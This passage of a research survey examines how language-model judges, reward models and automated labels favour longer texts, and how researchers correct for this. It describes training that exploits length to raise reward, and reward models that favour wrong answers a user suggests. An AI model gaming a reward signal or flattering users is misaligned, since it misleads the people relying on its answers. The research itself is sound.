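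The proof applies only if the edit preserves quality, and Shin and Sala acknowledge that this is hard to guarantee. Lengthening a text can make its tone more formal, dilute its information, or add or remove errors. The researchers who lengthened legal documents faced the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues had people check each pair, which helps with overall quality but may miss small changes that affect a model's score.

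### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that unintended changes made while rewriting a text for length can reverse the apparent effect of length. They studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score answers. One of their examples is a 71-word explanation of why shaking your limbs feels good after a stretch. They told GPT-4o to make it longer and change nothing else. The new version had 117 words, and the reward rose from 0.113 to 0.127. But GPT-4o had also repaired a garbled phrase. When it then shortened its own version to 56 words, the reward rose again, to 0.138.

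Comparing the original with the longer version suggests that length raises the reward by 0.013. Comparing the two versions that GPT-4o wrote suggests that length lowers it by 0.011. RATE always uses the second comparison:

effect of length = average of (reward for the longer rewrite − reward for the shorter rewrite)

For a short original, GPT-4o lengthens the text and then shortens the result. For a long one, it does the reverse. GPT-4o has rewritten both texts in each comparison, so its tendency to tidy up the writing should affect them equally.

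To test this, Reber and colleagues added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel. Starting with a vowel shouldn't affect the reward, but GPT-4o corrected the errors while rewriting the openings. Comparing originals with single rewrites therefore made an opening vowel appear to lower the reward, and this apparent effect grew as the researchers added more errors, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

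The method works only if GPT-4o's unintended changes are the same on average in both directions and add the same amount to the reward whether the text is long or short. The first condition is doubtful for length, because a model asked for a longer answer may add explanation and one asked for a shorter answer may drop it. That difference wouldn't cancel, so RATE's estimate of the effect of length would include it. The second condition can fail too. When Zhang and colleagues put a major error in the first segment, the error changed MetricX-24's score less as they added correct segments. Correcting a text could therefore change its score by different amounts at different lengths.

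On the reward models that Reber and colleagues tested, comparing long answers with short ones gave a much larger effect of length than RATE did. They suggest that the "length bias" other researchers have reported may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Eight randomly chosen examples in their appendix show the effect of the second rewrite. When each original is compared with its first rewrite, the longer text gets the higher reward in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When the two rewrites are compared, the longer text gets the higher reward in five of the eight, by an average of 0.002.

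Eight examples are too few to estimate the effect, and the main results cover only a few reward models from 2024. The criticism of single rewrites is still serious and applies to other studies. Soumik compared each original answer with one expanded version, so Llama 3.3-70B's 44-point preference for padding may partly reflect better wording. Better wording probably doesn't explain the whole preference, since Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the originals in the same pairs.

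### Padding and duplication

Appending fixed text to a document lengthens it without a rewriting model that could also improve the original wording. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tried this on 545 short responses from a test of skills such as teamwork and communication. Students read about a situation and explained what they would do. The scoring system used GPT-5 models to identify relevant features of each response and a regression to turn those features into a score from 1 to 5.

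| Text added to the response | Average words | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 61.6 | 3.09 |
| A restatement of the situation | 95.7 | 3.12 |
| A stock sentence about being respectful | 66.0 | 3.28 |
| A second copy of the response | 107.4 | 2.82 |

Restating the situation made responses 77% longer but barely changed the average score. Duplicating the responses lowered the average score by 0.29 points. Walsh and Ivan contrast this with an earlier scorer, built on an older kind of language model, whose scores rose by 0.93 on a six-point scale when researchers duplicated the essays.

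The score probably fell after duplication because the system penalises repetition rather than length, since the restatement added nearly as many words without lowering the score. A human reader might also penalise repetition. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests judge models by treating an answer with repeated sentences as strictly worse than the original, so a judge that prefers the repetitive answer must be rewarding length.

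An average can also hide larger effects on some responses. The stock sentence raised the average score by only 0.17 points, but it reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that weak responses gained the most. If the relation between old and new scores is linear, responses that first scored 1.2 gained at least 0.4 points on average, so a student with little to say would benefit from memorising the sentence.

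Walsh and Ivan tested one system on one assessment, and both work for the company that runs it. They recommend that other developers run the same tests on their own scorers.

### Why ignoring padding isn't enough

A program that only counted the different words in a response would pass the duplication test, so a good score must also respond to changes in content. Walsh and Ivan tested this by matching responses with the wrong questions, which changed their relevance but not their length. The average score fell from 3.11 to 2.38 when the new question tested the same skill, and to 1.69 when it tested a different one, so the system clearly responds to relevance. This test doesn't show whether the system also distinguishes good relevant answers from mediocre ones. The evidence for that is its agreement with trained human raters, which was about as close as the raters' agreement with each other.

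*Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) combines the two tests. It adds three kinds of text to an answer: irrelevant passages, repetition, and new relevant material from other answers to the same question. A score that measured only length would rise equally for all three. The paper's score changed little for the first two and rose substantially more for the third. However, the test is not fully independent of the score, because the researchers used numerical representations of meaning to decide which passages were relevant, and the score also relies on such representations.

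Shin and Sala edited the verbosity, formatting or presentation of texts and measured how much each judge model's scores changed. Judges whose scores changed more tended to agree less with the correct labels, but the strength of this relation varied between data sets. On tasks with two possible answers, adjusting the panel's scores and giving the more sensitive judges less weight was an average of 2.2 percentage points more accurate than the best existing way of combining the judges. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the adjusted panel matched people's choices only 64.6% of the time.

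## Reward models: what happens when a score linked to length is optimised

In the tests described so far, nobody wrote the documents to get a high score. Chatbot developers also use scores in training, which changes the answers the chatbot writes. A score that agrees well with people on a fixed set of answers can then lose much of that agreement, because training reinforces anything that raises the score, including length.

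### From human choices to a training signal

A reward model is a language model adapted to give each answer a single number, the reward. Developers fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers to the same prompt. They use the same Bradley–Terry formula as Chatbot Arena, except that each answer has its own strength, its reward. The predicted choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same number to the reward of every answer to one prompt doesn't change the predictions. The human choices therefore don't determine how rewards should compare across prompts.

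The developers then train a second language model by reinforcement learning. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity that training maximises is roughly

average reward − λ × distance from the original model

where the distance measures how far the probabilities of different answers have moved. A larger λ keeps the trained model closer to the original. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A simpler way to use a reward model, called best-of-n, involves no training. The language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward.

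### Choosing the best of 16 answers

Suppose a reward equals an answer's quality plus twice its length in words, both measured in standard deviations. In a fixed sample of answers by many writers, quality and length correlate at 0.50, because people who know more write more. The reward then correlates with quality at 0.76. It also passes a test that controls for length, with a correlation of 1, because answers of equal length differ in reward only through quality.

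Now one language model writes 16 answers to the same question, and we keep the answer with the highest reward. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so

gain in quality = 1.77 × correlation of reward and quality among the 16

in standard deviations. With standard deviations of 1.5 points for quality and 100 words for length, the result depends on how quality and length are related among these 16 answers:

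| Correlation of quality and length among the 16 | Gain in quality | Extra length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 2.0 points | 167 words |
| 0 | 1.2 points | 158 words |
| −0.50 | 0.0 points | 153 words |

Choosing by quality alone would gain 2.6 points. The top row assumes that the relation in the fixed sample still holds, which there is little reason to expect. One model wrote all 16 answers, so they don't reflect differences in knowledge between writers, and the longest may be the ones in which the model rambled. In the bottom row, a reward that passed every check on the fixed sample selects answers that are 153 words longer and no better. Choosing from 1,000 answers instead of 16 would make the chosen answers even longer without improving them.

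Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-n, because it can produce answers longer than any in the sample that people judged.

### How much of the reward came from length in 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in training came from longer answers. They trained versions of Llama-7B, an early open model, on three data sets. WebGPT contains human choices between answers to general questions, Stack uses votes from a technical forum, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences.

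They sorted answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and calculated how much the average reward rose within each band. Averaging these rises, weighted by the number of answers in each band, gives the gain that a shift towards longer answers can't explain:

share not due to length = average gain within bands / total gain

| Data set | Average length before and after | Share of gain not due to length |
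| --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 tokens | 27.2% |

The 2.0% is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell in the same length band. When Singhal and colleagues raised λ, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15.1%, which is still small. The share on Stack may be higher partly because answers there were already close to the length limit before training.

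On fixed data, the WebGPT reward model matched 61.5% of the human choices, compared with 55.7% for always picking the longer answer. But among eight answers to the same question, its rewards correlated with length at 0.72. The reward favoured long answers strongly, although the human choices favoured them only slightly. Singhal and colleagues suggest that most of the human choices were hard to learn from and that length was an easy pattern to learn. The reward model's most confident predictions, both right and wrong, tended to follow length.

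They then replaced the reward model with a formula that used only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The targets were 156, 250 and 120 tokens for WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. The table shows how often a group of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the original model's:

| Data set | Trained on the reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of 8 original answers |
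| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone reproduced three-quarters of the improvement on WebGPT and all of it on the other two datasets, so the learned rewards were hardly more useful than a length target. However, the last column is evidence that the raters were not simply rewarding length. On WebGPT, the model trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight original answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more. When they removed the penalty, the answers on RLCD were longer, but their win rate fell from 64% to 51%.

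### Newer reward models can penalise length

Developers responded by choosing training data that didn't favour long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the results on school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). They recorded how often five reward models scored the correct answer above the wrong one:

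| Reward model | Correct answer, usual length | Correct answer, wordy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa beat chance only when the correct answer was also the longer one. The four newer models did worse when the correct answer was wordy. Some of this penalty may be for repetition, but it is hard to justify scoring a wrong answer above a correct one because the correct one is wordy.

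A correlation with length would not have shown this effect of padding. On RewardBench 2, a standard collection of prompts and answers, the newer models' rewards had rank correlations with length of 0.27 to 0.47, possibly because better answers in that collection are longer. A reward can therefore rise with length across a mixed collection and still fall when someone pads a particular answer.

Other biases also remained. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer lowered the five models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they got right without the suggestion. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and uncertainty biases by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activations. Removing a direction for agreement with the user also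 tended to reduce agreement when the user was right.

### Removing length from the reward

One remedy is to regress the reward on length and use the residual as the score. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) does this with a smooth curve and reports an average gain of 3.11 points across 33 reward models on the original RewardBench.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested the method with best-of-64 selection in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Across all the answers to a set of general prompts, the method cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the five reward models, the correlation changed from positive to negative.

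The example of 16 answers shows how this can happen. In the fixed sample, each standard deviation of length raises the reward by 2.5, of which 2 comes from the reward's own weight on length and 0.5 from the better quality of longer answers. Subtracting 2.5 × length therefore overcorrects, leaving quality − 0.5 × length. If length and quality are unrelated among the 16 answers, this corrected reward correlates with length at −0.45 and picks answers 79 words shorter than average. The correction still raises the gain in quality from 1.2 points to 2.4.

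On mathematics problems the error went the other way, and the correlations within prompts ended up positive for all five reward models. One possible reason is that harder problems have longer solutions and lower rewards. The fitted curve would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would favour longer solutions.

The effect on the chosen answers was modest. Average accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 62.1% to 61.2%, and length-adjusted win rates on the general prompts stayed between 48% and 51%. Removing the length direction from the activations did better on average, though the researchers who made this comparison also developed that method. More generally, a length correction should be fitted and checked among answers to the same prompt.

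### When a length penalty changes something else

Lamparth and colleagues argue that suppressing one bias can also shift training towards another, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. Each row averages four training runs:

| Penalty per 100 tokens | Average length | Stated confidence | Accuracy on trivia | Accuracy on multiple choice |
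| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 204 tokens | 80% | 56% | 61% |
| 4 | 188 tokens | 82% | 52% | 61% |
| 8 | 170 tokens | 84% | 41% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, answers were 17% shorter, but the model got many more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused these changes.

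It is less clear whether substitution caused the damage. That explanation is plausible, since hedging takes words and this reward model's accuracy had fallen by 27 points when correct answers were hedged. But confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't test whether the reward came to depend more on confidence. The penalty may have harmed factual recall in some other way. The size of the harm is also uncertain, because the 95% interval for trivia accuracy under the larger penalty runs from 29% to 52%.

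Their theoretical argument doesn't depend on this experiment. Suppose the reward is length + confidence + quality, and a correction removes length. In the fixed data the three are unrelated, so the correction looks perfect. If the features follow bell curves in the original model's answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, the correction changes the trained model's answers by

change in quality = −r(length, quality) / λ

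change in confidence = −r(length, confidence) / λ

where the correlations are those among the original model's own answers. If its longer answers are worse, with a correlation of −0.5, removing length from the reward improves quality. If they are better, with a correlation of 0.5, removing length lowers quality by the same amount. If length also correlates with confidence, confidence changes too. The fixed data are identical in every case, so no statistic calculated from them can show which will happen, even if it uses perfect measurements of quality.

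The proof requires the fixed data to differ from the original model's answers, as they do in standard reward-model benchmarks. If the fixed data are a sample of those answers, researchers can estimate the effect of training by giving more weight to answers with high rewards. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the original model rarely writes.

### What removing length costs

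Even a correction that works as intended may remove something people want. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) compared two common corrections on WebGPT. One balances the training data so that the preferred answer is equally often longer and shorter. The other, Odin, trains separate outputs for length and quality, then discards the length output. Their own method keeps both outputs and learns from the prompt how much length should count.

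| Reward model | Matches human choice | Errors when people chose the longer answer | Errors when people chose the shorter answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both common corrections lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on pairs in which people had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive", whether or not the question needed a long answer. Any reward model that picks the longer answer less often will tend to make more errors on these pairs and fewer on the others, so this increase is weaker evidence of harm than it sounds.

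The table's figures imply that people chose the longer answer in roughly 59% of pairs, the uncorrected reward model in 74%, the two corrected models in 48% and the adaptive one in 60%. The uncorrected model exaggerated the human preference for length, and the two corrected models did not show it. Always picking the longer answer would have matched about 59% of the human choices, as many as either corrected model did.

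Some of the lost accuracy may be worth losing, if people sometimes chose long answers only because they looked thorough. To see the effect on finished answers, the researchers trained language models on each reward and had GPT-4o compare the results with those from the uncorrected reward:

| Reward used in training | Average length | Won | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 261 tokens | – | – |
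| Balanced data | 125 tokens | 25% | 45% |
| Odin | 206 tokens | 28% | 31% |
| Adaptive | 228 tokens | 37% | 28% |

Balancing the data clearly overcorrected for length, while Odin made answers 21% shorter with little loss of quality. GPT-4o may be biased towards long answers, but that can't explain why the adaptive method won with shorter ones. However, across five combinations of data set and base model, the adaptive method's reward model was always more accurate than those using the two common corrections, but more accurate than the uncorrected one only twice.

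Removing length's influence doesn't always make answers worse. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data by length, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 under the ordinary reward, and the simulated raters preferred them 57% of the time. After the same treatment on RLCD, the raters preferred the model's answers only 44% of the time.

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes another correction, but acknowledges that human preferences may depend on length, since users sometimes ask for long answers. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee add training pairs designed to separate content from verbosity. Separating them seems a better aim than a zero correlation between score and length, though it depends on edits that change one without changing the other.

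### What a test on fixed data can promise

Even if an analysis of fixed data shows that a reward contains information about quality beyond length, training may not use that information. Training optimises the whole reward, and making responses longer may be an easier way to raise it. Controlling for length in the analysis doesn't change the reward the language model receives.

A reward model's accuracy on fixed data still partly predicts the results of optimising against it. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which other researchers added different amounts of error to the training labels of ten reward models and then optimised against each one. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Accuracy is therefore good enough for discarding poor reward models, but reward models with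 similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

A stronger test is to optimise for the score slightly and examine the resulting answers. Developers could generate 64 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, then have people compare the highest-scoring answer with one picked at random, without knowing which is which. Comparing the same answers would also show whether selecting for the score had changed length, stated confidence or agreement with the user. This test requires no training, and repeating it with answers from a second language model would show whether the result depends on which model wrote them.

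Such checks are rare in published work. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in rewards or in preference training, and none measured both the quality of the optimised answers and the changes in other biases. A developer who measures both can rule out only the side effects they test for. Reinforcement learning may cause others that don't appear under best-of-64 selection, so people also need to compare answers during training.

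## Using scores in place of human labels in later research

Social scientists often use a model's scores as data for further analysis. A political scientist might have a language model rate the hostility of 20,000 social media posts, then compare men's posts with women's or regress the ratings on the writers' age and party. Researchers usually check the model's ratings against a sample of human labels, then analyse all the ratings as if people had assigned them. Economists now teach the statistics of this practice as a separate subject. *Estimation and Inference with AI-Generated Data* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) covered it in the Methods Lectures of the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER).

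A study that uses a model's scores in place of human labels can be biased even when the scores agree closely with people's judgements. If the score's errors rise with length and one group writes longer texts, the errors create a difference between the groups.

### Two groups whose texts differ in length

Suppose two groups have each written 10,000 texts. People would rate each group's texts at 6.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and their ratings are unrelated to length. The second group's texts are longer on average by one standard deviation of word count. A model's score equals the rating people would give, plus 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length above the first group's average, plus random error.

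The scores then average 6.0 in the first group and 6.3 in the second. If the score's errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 within each group, the usual 95% interval around this false gap of 0.3 is 0.26 to 0.34. Scoring more texts would narrow the interval without correcting the error.

This score would do well on most of the tests described so far. It correlates with the human ratings at 0.78. Length explains only 7% of its variance, and controlling for length raises the correlation to 0.80. The score does contain a lot of information beyond length. But the comparison between groups uses the whole score, including the part that comes from length, so

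gap in scores = gap in human ratings + gap in average error

where the error is the score minus the human rating. The average error across all the texts doesn't matter. If the score were 0.15 too low in one group and 0.15 too high in the other, its average error would be zero and the false gap would still be 0.3.

Adding length to the later regression removes the false gap here, but only because the human ratings are unrelated to length. Suppose instead that, for each standard deviation of length, the human ratings rise by 0.2 points and the score rises by 0.5, so that the groups' human ratings differ by 0.2. The gap in scores would then be 0.5, and controlling for length would reduce it to zero, so both estimates would differ from the 0.2 gap in human ratings.

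### Do the errors of real scores follow length?

A model's labelling errors sometimes depend on document length. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation*, Goodall, Shilton and colleagues (2026) had seven language models check 567 anthropological descriptions of rituals for features such as dancing. For each standard deviation increase in the log of a text's length in characters, the odds that a model correctly reported a feature as absent fell by 42%. A model that wrongly reported about 10% of absent features as present in a text of average length would do so for about 16% in a text one standard deviation longer. Its chance of detecting features that were present would hardly change. A researcher who relied on these labels might conclude that the cultures with the longest descriptions have the most elaborate rituals.

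The human coder may have made some of those errors. A single expert labelled almost all the features, and in a smaller comparison the human coders missed 51% of the features that were present. If people overlook more in long texts, some of the models' extra reports are correct.

Other data show no such pattern. In *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), two small models classified descriptions of conflict events in Nigeria, and the rank correlations between length in characters and classification error were −0.055 and 0.005. These results suggest that accuracy did not depend much on length, but an error rate doesn't show the direction of the errors. A model could misclassify a tenth of short reports, always understating the violence, and a tenth of long ones, always overstating it. The error rate would then be unrelated to length, but a comparison between short and long reports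 would still be badly wrong. The more useful check is the average signed error in each group, which requires human labels for both.

### Subtracting the average error

Once those labels exist, they can correct the result as well as check it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimate an average as

corrected average = average score on all texts − average of (score − human label) on the hand-labelled texts

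Survey statisticians call this formula the difference estimator. Prediction-powered inference extends it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, and requires no assumptions about how the model produces its scores.

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen texts from each group, with these results:

| Group | Average score, all texts | Average error, hand-labelled texts | Corrected average |
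| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter texts | 6.00 | 0.05 | 5.95 |
| Longer texts | 6.30 | 0.31 | 5.99 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The margin of error for the corrected gap combines the uncertainty in the average errors with the much smaller uncertainty in the average scores, whose variance is 1² + 0.8², or 1.64:

1.96 × √[2 × (0.8² / 200 + 1.64 / 10,000)] = 0.16

The interval therefore runs from −0.12 to 0.20, which includes zero, so the estimate no longer supports the apparent difference between the groups. Nearly all of the margin of error comes from the 200 hand labels, so scoring a million more texts would barely reduce it.

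Using the human labels alone would also avoid the false gap, with a margin of 1.96 × √(2 × 1² / 200), or 0.20. Reducing that to 0.16 would take about 300 hand labels per group, so the 20,000 scores have saved about 100 per group. That is useful, though perhaps less than someone hoping to avoid hand-labelling would expect. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that, across six applications, using a model reduced the number of labels needed to reach a conclusion by between 15%, in a study of gene activity, and 60%, in one of protein structure.

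A poor score can make the estimate less precise. If the errors had a standard deviation of 1.2, the margin would be 0.24, wider than with human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing a weight for the scores, from 0 (human labels only) to 1 (the formula above). The correction removes the false gap at any weight, so the choice affects only precision. In the example, the best weight is about 0.6 and reduces the margin from 0.16 to 0.12. With weighting, even the noisier score would give a margin of 0.15.

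The weight has to be estimated from the hand-labelled texts, and when there are few of them, using the scores can make the estimate less accurate. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated when the scores are worth using to estimate an average. For normally distributed data, the correlation between the scores and the hand labels must be at least 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of hand labels. This minimum is 0.07 with 200 labels and 0.24 with 20.

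*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) finds that keeping the model's probability for every category, instead of recording only the most likely category, can make the corrected regression more precise.

### Why the hand-labelled texts must be a random sample

The correction assumes that the score's average error is the same on the hand-labelled texts as on the rest of their group. Suppose the researcher saves money by giving annotators only texts of about the first group's average length. The score's average error on those texts is zero in both groups, so the correction subtracts nothing and the false gap of 0.3 remains.

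Labelling only the documents whose scores are unusual for their length, as suggested earlier for a different test, doesn't work here either, because the other documents have no chance of being selected.

The chances don't have to be equal, as long as the researcher knows them and none is zero. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, use this in a method called design-based supervised learning. They first train a second model on the hand-labelled texts to predict the human label from the score and any other known features, which could include length. They do this in rounds, so that no text's own label helps to predict it. Each hand-labelled text then gets a corrected label:

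corrected label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / chance of selection

The other texts keep their predicted labels, and the researcher runs the planned regression on the full set.

If a researcher chooses 200 texts from 10,000 to label by hand, each text has a 0.02 chance of selection. If a hand-labelled text has a predicted label of 6.4 and a human label of 6.0, its corrected label is 6.4 − 0.4 / 0.02, or −13.6. This makes no sense as a rating of one text, but it gives the right answer on average because the text also represents 49 others that nobody labelled. If the researcher had given long texts a 0.04 chance of selection and short texts a 0.01 chance, each prediction error would count 25 times for a long text and 100 times for a short one.

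The second model can be badly wrong without biasing the final result in large samples. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews methods for simulated survey responses and describes a simpler approach that does depend on an accurate model of the errors. The researcher estimates how the error varies with known features and subtracts the predicted error from every score. In the two-group example, this could mean subtracting 0.3 points per standard deviation of length. That works if length is the only problem. If the score is also too high for a dialect that one group uses more, and the researcher hasn't included dialect, part of the false gap remains.

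Egami and colleagues show that a model's labels can be accurate and still give invalid confidence intervals. In one simulation, the automated labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% intervals from a regression on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. The researchers also estimated how common each category was in 17 real data sets. For misinformation, the model's labels were 77.6% accurate, but the estimated share was off by 9 percentage points and the intervals contained the true share 0.6% of the time. Adding 100 hand labels and the correction raised that figure to 96.2%, with a typical error of 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 from the hand labels alone. For toxic language, the model's labels were only 56.6% accurate. The corrected intervals were still valid, but the typical error was 4.9 points instead of 5.0, so the model contributed almost nothing.

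### Prediction and estimation

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, explain why accuracy can be the right standard for one study but not another. In a prediction problem, a researcher uses a text to forecast an outcome, such as whether a bill will pass, and wants to know how often the forecast is right. The main danger is that the model has already seen the answer. For example, given half of a bill's description, GPT-4o could sometimes supply the rest word for word.

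In an estimation problem, the researcher uses the model's label in place of a measurement that people could have made, to learn something about the whole collection, such as whether Democrats sponsor more health bills. Ludwig and colleagues show that when the label is the outcome in a regression, the bias in each coefficient equals the corresponding coefficient from regressing the label's error on the same variables. In the two-group example, the bias is 0.3. A bound on the size of the errors limits the bias but doesn't show whether the errors correlate with the variable being studied.

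They tested this on 10,000 congressional bills whose topics trained annotators had labelled. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills and compared regressions on a model's labels with regressions corrected using 250 of the human labels. With GPT-5-nano, the 95% intervals contained the result from the human labels 78% of the time without the correction and 93% of the time with it, in the median case. In the worst 5% of cases, the uncorrected intervals contained it less than 39% of the time. The corrected estimates also had a smaller average squared error than estimates from the 250 human labels alone, in every combination of model, prompt, topic and variable.

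*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) is less favourable to the corrections. It used model labels to test for differences between two groups, and found false-positive risks of 30% to 38%, against a nominal 5%. Corrections reduced these risks, but with 1,000 human labels available, using those labels alone gave the best trade-off between types of error. The two studies used different measures of success and different numbers of labels, so both can be right. A researcher who can collect 1,000 human labels may gain little from adding the model.

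Human labels also limit a researcher's freedom to pick a convenient result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes the choice of a model as "an implicit choice of a particular error profile". When Ludwig and colleagues had five models label financial headlines with nine prompts each, the estimated relation between a positive headline and the stock's return over the next five days ranged from −1.8 to 0.5 across the middle 90% of combinations, so a researcher could have chosen a combination that gave either sign. After correction with human labels, every combination estimates the same quantity, and changing the prompt mainly changes the margin of error.

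### Twelve estimates of the same relation

Duan and Pelger, in *Inference with AI-Generated Covariates*, a recent NBER presentation, studied headlines from the same source over a longer period. They asked whether positive news about a company predicts its stock return the following month, using four models with three prompts each. People labelled the headlines for about 5% of the 107,495 combinations of stock and month.

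| Source of the sentiment labels | Coefficient | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve model–prompt pairs, uncorrected | 0.083 to 0.226 | varies by pair |
| Human labels alone | 0.561 | −0.027 to 1.149 |
| Models corrected with human labels | 0.312 | 0.010 to 0.614 |

A coefficient of 0.312 means that returns were 0.31 percentage points higher in the month after uniformly positive news than in the month after neutral news. Anchoring the models to human labels replaced twelve estimates with a single estimate, whose interval was about half as wide as the interval from human labels alone.

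The models had labelled 75% to 86% of the headlines correctly, which Duan and Pelger say gives a "false sense of security". Sentiment is the explanatory variable in this regression, and random errors in an explanatory variable usually pull its coefficient towards zero. That would explain why all twelve uncorrected estimates were below the corrected one. Errors that followed some other variable weren't the main problem here. By contrast, in the two-group example, where the score is the outcome, random errors only widen the interval.

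The evidence that the uncorrected estimates were wrong is weaker than the table may suggest, because the corrected interval includes all twelve. Duan and Pelger say the uncorrected estimates understate the relation by about 40%, but this assumes the true value is 0.312, and the data are compatible with a much smaller or larger figure. A stronger argument for the correction is that its margin of error accounts for the models' mistakes, unlike the uncorrected margins.

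Their design also favours stock-months on which the models disagreed, where hand-labelling is most useful. These had up to a 7.9% chance of selection, and the rest had at least 3.5%. This minimum keeps the correction valid. The method then gives more weight to the more reliable models. In their simulations, correcting three models but weighting them equally produced intervals about three times as wide as using the human labels alone, so correcting the bias doesn't guarantee a useful estimate.

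### When the raters like length too

All of these methods treat the human labels as correct. Suppose the two groups' texts are equally good, but the raters, like the model, add 0.3 points per standard deviation of length, as some essay markers may do. The average error is then zero in both groups, so the correction subtracts nothing and the gap of 0.3 remains. If the raters add only 0.1, the corrected gap is 0.1. The method estimates the gap people would have found by labelling all 20,000 texts, including any credit they give for length. Labelling more texts would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the effect of length on the raters' judgements.

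Having an expert review part of the sample can help correct for bias in the human labels. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, point out that a correction based on ordinary coders' labels "inherits the human bias". In their method, an expert reviews a random subset of the texts the coders labelled. The expert's verdicts correct the coders' labels, which in turn correct the model's. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed texts, provided the coders' labels contained useful information.

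Expert review would remove the coders' preference for length only if the expert doesn't share it. Chew and Williams define the true label of a subjective text as the one their review procedure would assign, so the procedure has to account for length. Reviewers could list the distinct points in each text before rating it, or rate summaries of equal length that someone else had checked for missing content. Asking a more senior person to read the same long texts may reproduce the preference.
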